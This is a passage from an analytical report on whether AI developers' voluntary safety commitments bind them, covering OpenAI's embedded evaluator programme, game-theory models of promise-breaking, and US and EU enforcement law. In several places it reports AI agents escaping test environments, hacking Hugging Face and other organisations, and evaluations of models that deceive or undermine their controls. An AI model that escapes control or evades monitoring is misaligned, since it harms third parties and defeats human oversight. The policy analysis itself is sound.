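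Amodei had also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which is hard to distinguish from editorial control.

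OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms varied a great deal:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work.
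- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for faults such as deception.
- METR is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.
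- Goodfire is to examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's staff work under restrictions that few employees face. They may talk freely only to colleagues whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes far. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

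OpenAI did cite a commitment in its announcement, writing "These efforts also support our commitments under the White House Accord". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI did not admit that, though it was certainly under pressure, as California sued it over the Hugging Face attack on the day of the announcement. But the accord had no deadlines at that point, so OpenAI could have waited without breaking it.

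Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that the programme was happening at all. He thought it plausibly satisfied the accord but fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. His criticism seems fair. OpenAI named the accord, which it could more easily claim to have kept, but a company that treated every promise as a standard would also explain why it had not yet met the stronger pledge.

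The reaction to the programme may be better evidence of a social obligation than the programme itself. Researchers quoted Altman's words back at OpenAI and thought they were entitled to complain. OpenAI argued about what was feasible and said it would do more, but did not claim that a chief executive's pledge binds nobody. Hart describes states responding similarly when accused of breaking international law: they argue about the facts. So some people outside the company treat the pledge as binding, and OpenAI at least finds it awkward to deny that it is.

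How freely OpenAI's staff can talk to outside evaluators is also disputed. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes two of them as believing they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they were right, it would be strong evidence against the view that OpenAI accepts its commitments as duties, because the company would have punished people for helping with evaluations it had promised to allow.

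### Lapses and late disclosure

California's lawsuit against OpenAI contains the most serious allegations about conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI knew the models were dangerous when it tested them.

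No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS that it had worked extensively and transparently on the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a reasonable complaint about the lawsuit, but if every major developer has had trouble controlling its models in tests, the promises to keep risks within limits are less effective than any one company's record suggests.

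The public also learned of some incidents late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

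A delay like this can mean that a company hid an incident or that it failed to notice one. Hiding it would suggest that the company did not accept a duty to be open, while failing to notice it would suggest poor monitoring, which is compatible with good intentions. Either way, it is difficult to call the delay a breach, because the companies that signed the 2023 commitments agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards but set no deadline. The White House accord does cover hacking by models, but the companies signed it only after these intrusions.

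### Why promises without penalties may erode

Developers that sincerely accept a commitment may still abandon it if their rivals profit from breaking theirs. A prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers illustrates how large a penalty would have to be to prevent this. Developers A and B have each promised to run a slow safety test and must decide whether to keep that promise. Higher numbers are better for the developer.

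| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A breaks its promise | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both break their promises and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

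If a developer loses 2.5 whenever it breaks its promise, keeping the promise becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping its own and −1.5 by breaking it. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because 2 is the most a developer can gain by a breach. A penalty of 1.5 would deter a developer from breaking its promise when its rival does, but it would still gain by being the only one to break its promise.

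These figures assume that every breach is discovered. If only one breach in four were, the penalty would have to be above 8 to have the same effect. Safety tests take place inside the company, so a real penalty might have to be much larger than the profit from skipping a test.

The penalty could be lost customers or a guilty conscience. If breaking their word felt worse to both developers than losing 2, they would keep it without an enforcer. But a developer may mind only as long as its rival is keeping its word too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind take roughly this attitude in their frameworks, which make some safeguards depend on what competitors do. Suppose breaking a promise to a faithful rival feels as bad as losing 2.5, and breaking one to a cheat doesn't feel bad at all. Each developer then prefers to keep its promise if the other does, and otherwise to break it. The arrangement can last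 for years on trust and then collapse after a single suspected breach. This is why Hart's "voluntary co-operation" needs sanctions, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause alone.

Repeated choices also give developers a reason to keep their promises. Suppose the two developers face the same choice with each new model, and one breach ends their cooperation for good. The developer that breaks its promise gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round because each developer gets 1 instead of 3. It comes out ahead only if it expects, on average, less than one further round. A developer might expect this if it thought the next model would put it permanently ahead.

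### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a more elaborate race between two developers. In each round, a developer can work safely, which is slower and costs money, or skip safety precautions. Both earn a little from the market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A winner that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

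The outcome depends on the probability of disaster and on *s*, the speed of a developer that cuts corners when a safe one has a speed of 1. The model has three zones:

- If the probability is below 1 − 1/*s*, cutting corners is better for each developer and for the two together.
- If it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), working safely is better for each and for both.
- Between these values, the two would do better if both worked safely, but cutting corners spreads anyway.

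If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the middle zone runs from about 33% to 78%.

In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before a race to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both want it, and only developers who made it can be punished for cutting corners. Some developers keep the agreement, some break it, and some refuse to make one. Others keep it and also punish a partner who breaks it, which slows both developers down. Developers in a population of 100 tend to copy those who are doing better, and Han and colleagues calculated how common each strategy becomes.

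In the lower part of the middle zone, players who made agreements and punished those who broke them came to dominate. At higher risks, most players worked safely without needing an agreement. At low risks, most refused to make one and openly cut corners, and nobody punished them because they had broken no promise. Punishing everyone who cut corners, whether or not they had promised anything, discouraged risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results to punishment by the other player. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

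Han and colleagues concluded that voluntary commitments need sanctions to work, and they describe their proposal as closer to enforceable law than to soft law. Their model supports this conclusion for races like the one they describe. It gives weaker support for letting developers decline to make any commitment, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that cut corners. Cutting corners can therefore look beneficial even when a real disaster would kill people who had no stake in the race. The model also doesn't allow developers to rewrite their commitments halfway through.

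## American law that penalises a developer for breaking its own promises

In the model by Han and colleagues, commitments worked when developers were free to decline them but faced punishment for breaking them. American law treats some public promises in roughly this way. No federal statute tells developers which safety promises to make, but several laws impose penalties or damages when a promise turns out to be false. Since January 2026, California has also penalised large developers that depart from their own safety frameworks.

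A hypothetical promise shows how these laws differ. In January, a developer publishes the sentence "We will not deploy a model above threshold T without safeguard S." T could be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and S could be a filter that outside testers have failed to bypass. In June, the developer's newest model tests above T. S will take another three months to finish, but the developer releases the model without it and leaves the sentence on its website.

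The sentence is a non-independent norm in Kelsen's sense only if it gets its authority from a higher norm and affects when officials impose sanctions. The second condition is much easier to meet than the first.

### Deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) explains that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

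The commission has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages would disappear after a few seconds, although recipients had easy ways to keep them, and it settled with the FTC in 2014. A safety promise can mislead people too. A hospital choosing between chatbots would reasonably read the January sentence as describing how the developer behaves, which is false from June.

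It may be harder to show that the sentence is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut that presumption. A student choosing a chatbot for homework probably doesn't consider whether it could help a poisoner. The law of deception also mainly protects customers, but the people most at risk from the missing safeguard are third parties.

The sanction is also limited, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act under section 5 alone. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

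The January sentence helps determine whether the FTC can act, but it fails Kelsen's first condition because Congress prohibited deception without giving companies the power to make rules. The FTC could also act on a developer's false claim that its servers were in Ohio, though that claim is not a norm. An FTC order telling the developer to keep models above T off the market until S was ready would meet that condition, even if it repeated the website word for word, because the commission would have made it with authority from Congress.

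A developer that deletes the January sentence in May and releases the model in June is fairly safe from a charge of deception, but it could still be accused of unfairness. Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, promised not to share customers' personal details, then changed its policy and applied the change to details it already held. In 2004 the FTC charged that this was unfair. A customer who had paid for a year of the developer's service because of the January sentence could make a similar complaint, but it would be weaker because she can stop using the model, while Gateway's customers could not take their details back.

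### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

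In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas request documents about security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies partly on an unnamed source quoted by Axios. The commission also reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives.

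It isn't publicly known whether the FTC's inquiry relies on broken promises. The request for marketing materials would fit such a case, because the FTC would have to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But investigators might request the same documents to show that a practice was unfair, which requires no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The commission has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

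### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

States have their own versions of section 5, and California's case against OpenAI relies on one that prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the company's public assurances about its testing misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court agrees, the case would be a clear example of a sanction for breaking a safety promise.

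The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks civil penalties, which this law caps at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

Such a case needs evidence from inside the company, so even a clear promise is hard to enforce if the company can keep outsiders from learning what it did. California's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that he had served the company with a subpoena in late September. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI replied to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving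 blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. The Florida Attorney General combined the same two kinds of claim in a lawsuit in June 2026, and also asked the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability may deter a chief executive who would not be deterred by a fine on the company.

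### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits untrue or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers shares in both private and listed companies. Investors who sue must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

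Massey Energy, an American coal company, had praised its safety record to investors before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Its share price fell, and shareholders sued. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million.

Someone who bought the AI developer's shares in July might have a similar claim if the executives knew that S was missing and the shares fell when a newspaper reported this. But the damages would go to shareholders, not to people the model had endangered. If the early release went well and the share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to claim. The SEC could still bring a case, because it does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

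Reasonable investors don't rely on statements such as "we are committed to safety", so courts often dismiss claims about them. The January sentence is specific enough to be risky, but the developer could reduce the risk by making it vaguer before anyone bought shares. As with section 5, the sentence helps determine whether a sanction applies, but the developer had no legal authority to make a norm by publishing it.

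### Negligence

If somebody uses the June model to make a nerve agent, a victim who sues the developer for negligence will mainly argue that a reasonable developer would have waited for S. Other developers' practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather reports and lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because radios were cheap and useful, and the whole industry might have been slow to adopt them. Developers therefore can't reliably escape liability by all dropping the same safeguard.

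The January sentence would also help the victim. Many American courts let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard. One reason is that a company would otherwise be worse off for setting itself a higher standard than the law requires.

A promise matters more if people rely on it for protection. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had posted a watchman at a level crossing, and people who knew this took his absence as a sign that no train was coming. When he was absent without warning and a train hit a truck, the court held the railway liable. Similarly, a company that removed its own filters because the developer had promised S might have a claim. The poisoned stranger probably couldn't say that she had relied on the promise. She would also have to answer the argument that the poisoner, not the developer, caused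 her injuries.

The developer would gain little here by deleting the sentence in May. If S was a reasonable precaution, it was still reasonable in June, and the deleted sentence would show that the developer had known about the danger. But because the duty exists without the sentence, the sentence is evidence about that duty and not a non-independent norm.

### Government contracts

Kelsen treated contracts as legal norms made by private people, so a promise in a government contract meets both his conditions. If a federal hospital buys the model under a contract that requires the developer to follow its January framework, the sentence about T and S becomes an enforceable term. If the developer breached that term, the hospital could end the contract or claim damages.

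Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly seeks payment while concealing a material breach may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

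If the contract refers to the January version of the framework, the developer cannot weaken this promise by editing its website. If careless drafting makes the contract refer to the framework "as amended from time to time", the buyer can lose most of this protection, because the developer's later edits then change the promise.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a developer's own framework legally binding on it. In the Act's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, legislators noted that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. They then made publication compulsory, which is the route from voluntary practice to legislation that Wildeford described.

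The duty to publish a framework applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include:

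- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights
- its management of risks from models that it uses only internally.

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

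A developer that publishes the January sentence in its framework and then releases the model without S breaks its duty to comply with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

The sentence now meets both of Kelsen's conditions. The legislature directed the developer to write a framework, and a court would need the sentence to decide whether the developer owed a penalty. In effect, the developer makes law for itself. Under section 5, the sentence was only a fact that triggered the statute. Here it is also a standard, because the duty is to "comply with" the framework, and one can comply only with a standard. SB 53 also provides part of the shared test that the voluntary commitments lacked. For a large developer in California, a promise counts if it is in the framework. A chief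 executive's remark in an interview doesn't count, although it can still break the Act's rule against false statements.

That rule prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt. The developer in the example would break a second rule if it told customers in June that it was following its framework.

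SB 53 does little to stop a developer from changing its promises. The developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission or have to show that the new version is as safe. The Act does not expressly require the developer to publish a change before acting on it, so a developer might amend its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the amendment at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that the old version was misleading while it was the only one the public could read. A court might well agree, but legislators could easily have avoided the problem.

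Companies may also try to keep their more ambitious promises outside the Act. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The Act defines a framework by its content, not its title, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count. If only the compliance framework counts, the Act never required Anthropic to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it weakened in February 2026.

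The penalty is small for companies of this size. Even a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Suppose releasing the model three months early is worth $20 million and the attorney general discovers one breach in four. A penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make waiting the better choice. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The penalty would be far too small if the whole release counted as one, but it could be just large enough if each of about 90 days counted separately.

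Some duties in the Act have no penalty of their own. A developer below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The attorney general might sue over such a breach under the ban on "unlawful" practices in the state's unfair competition law. Kelsen's theory requires this kind of search for a sanction elsewhere in the legal order.

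SB 53 also helps expose breaches. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include independent evaluators, so the protection would be of limited use to an employee dismissed for speaking to one. Two former OpenAI employees believe they were dismissed for this reason.

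Developers may not have to report some loss-of-control incidents. A model's escape must be reported if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack if it causes catastrophic harm. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can be reportable even if it hurts no one, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. Whether the Hugging Face attack met these conditions depends on exactly what OpenAI's agents did.

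### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that the company had released it without them.

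OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

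The timing counts against OpenAI, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can clarify it before a release, when the answer doesn't yet determine whether it has broken the rule. But OpenAI's interpretation may still have been correct, and the statute has no rule for how courts should resolve doubts. In contract cases, courts sometimes read unclear terms against the party that wrote them. If they read frameworks the same way, developers would have a good reason to write them clearly.

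The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. California's later lawsuit does not appear to enforce SB 53, since its caption cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

### Other states, and federal attempts to override them

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits.

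Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who should check AI developers. The original version of SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have some protection against injury claims. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors from January 2027, with rules on conflicts of interest.

SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could remove its penalties, but so far it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The department has since merged its AI task force into a new body that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, according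 to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. Under the draft, a law such as Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures against these laws is a statute. An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal SB 53, but pressure may lead states to weaken their laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

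Sponsors introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The original version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers much of this, though developers and states could argue about whether a law already in force is "new". On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

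Her party won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the outline's chances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. Industry still wants a single national standard. At a 1 December debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the head of a technology trade group warned that differing state rules would be hardest on small companies. A Republican legislator from Utah objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

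### The promise about threshold T, route by route

The table covers the case where the developer releases the model in June without S. The last column gives the result of applying Kelsen's two conditions to the January sentence.

| Route | Duty | Breach | Who imposes what | Could the developer weaken the promise first? | Non-independent norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Do not deceive consumers | Leaving the sentence online after it has become false | The FTC orders the company to stop; a court can impose penalties for breaking the order | Yes, mostly, by withdrawing it openly | No, unless an FTC order adopts it |
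| Securities law | Do not mislead investors | Knowingly or recklessly letting investors rely on it | A court awards damages to investors, or penalties in a case brought by the SEC | Yes, for investors who buy later | No |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care | Releasing without S, if a reasonable developer would have waited | A court awards damages to people who are harmed | Yes, but the duty of care remains | No |
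| Government contract | Keep the agreed terms | Supplying the model without S | The agency ends the contract; a court awards damages, tripled for some false claims | Only if the contract allows it | Yes |
| SB 53 | Comply with the published framework | Releasing without S | A court imposes up to $1 million per violation, at the attorney general's request | Yes, with publication and reasons within 30 days | Yes |

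### Whether these laws reward vague promises

One objection is that laws of this kind require developers to be consistent, not safe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, requiring developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

Suppose a second developer has promised only that it "may consider additional safeguards where appropriate", and it releases an equally dangerous model, also without S. Only the first developer faces a penalty. A sensible lawyer would advise the first developer to adopt similarly vague wording. Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the Act didn't create the habit, but it gives companies a reason to keep it.

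The objection works well against the law of deception and SB 53's duty to comply, but not against negligence, public nuisance or the FTC's power over unfair practices. Those concern the danger itself, so the second developer's vague wording would not protect it.

SB 53's defenders can point first to its disclosure rules. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Customers and journalists could then see if a developer with a vague framework had found a serious danger and done little about it. This puts some pressure on the developer, but only if people read the summaries and care. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, although it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can.

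The Act's list of ten subjects also limits how vague a framework can be. A framework that omits thresholds does not comply, and its developer can be penalised. But the developer only has to describe its approach. It could write that a model crosses the threshold "when our experts judge the risk unacceptable", and the Act sets no number or test that would rule this out.

An auditor could discover that S doesn't work even though the first developer says it does, which outsiders might never find out. But an auditor who only compared the second developer's conduct with its framework would have to report no violations. To deal with vagueness, the auditor would also need authority to judge whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 doesn't require either kind of audit, only a description of how the developer approaches using third parties.

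The objection is therefore largely right about SB 53, but consistency still has some value. A penalty for breaking published promises gives a developer willing to wait for S some of the assurance about its rivals that Hart wanted from sanctions. The 30-day rule removes much of that assurance, because a rival might weaken its framework and release a model before anyone else knew about the change.

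Legislators could fix this without choosing T or S themselves, by making a weaker framework take effect only 90 days after the developer publishes it. The developer in the example would then have had to wait from June until about September, when S would have been ready anyway.

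## The EU code of practice: a voluntary way to meet a mandatory duty

SB 53 penalises a large developer for departing from its own framework, which it can change. The European Union's AI Act imposes the safety duty directly, so a company cannot escape it by withdrawing a promise. Companies can choose how to show that they have met the duty, and following the code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way.

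### The duties and the fines

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Under the Act, a company that puts such a model on the EU market is a provider. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

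Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
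- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

These duties took effect in August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

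Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks these duties intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

Together, these articles make what Kelsen called a complete norm: if a provider fails to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Commission may fine it, whether or not the provider has signed the code.

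### What signing does

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the current code, which was published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

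A signatory may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance through "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

The duties apply to every provider, whether or not it signs the code. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a statement that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, the code's own objectives state that following it is not enough to ensure compliance. Signing can still affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under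 a code into account.

The right to rely on the code is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a kettle meets the harmonised standard for kettles, the law presumes it is safe, and an inspector who disagrees has to show why. Articles 53 and 55 offer AI providers the same presumption, but no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. Providers can rely on the code until one is published.

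Suppose a provider follows every measure in the code, but an official suspects it has missed a serious risk. Under a harmonised standard, the official would have to start by presuming that the provider complied. Under the code, the provider has a good argument that it complied, but the official doesn't have to presume so. The Commission must establish a breach before it can fine anyone, so the difference probably matters most earlier, when officials are deciding whether to accept a provider's account of its own risks.

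### The power to give a code general validity

The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a kind of binding secondary legislation, and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act didn't define that phrase, but it more likely meant that every authority in the EU had to accept the code as a proper route to compliance than that the code applied even to companies that had not signed. The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for codes that companies remain free to join.

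The Commission appears never to have used its power to approve a code by implementing act. A package of amendments to the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, removed that power in July 2026, days before enforcement began. According to the final text, published by the Council of the EU, codes don't strictly need this approval because they have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

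If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can instead impose common rules on all providers under Article 56(9). Companies that dislike compulsory rules therefore have a reason to keep the voluntary code credible.

### From the statute to a document

Article 55 says that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, but not who inside the company should do it. The safety and security chapter answers that question in Measure 8.1. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities:

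- risk oversight, which a board committee might take on
- risk ownership, meaning the day-to-day management of the risks
- risk support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer
- risk assurance, meaning checks on whether the whole process is adequate, for example by internal auditors.

Under Measure 1.1, the provider describes this allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the EU version of the frameworks that companies first published voluntarily. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

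The allocation resembles the four layers in the White House accord. But signatories of the code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and the AI Office can ask questions about it. If a company made its head of sales responsible for assurance, an official could see this and object, whereas nobody has the job of checking this under the accord.

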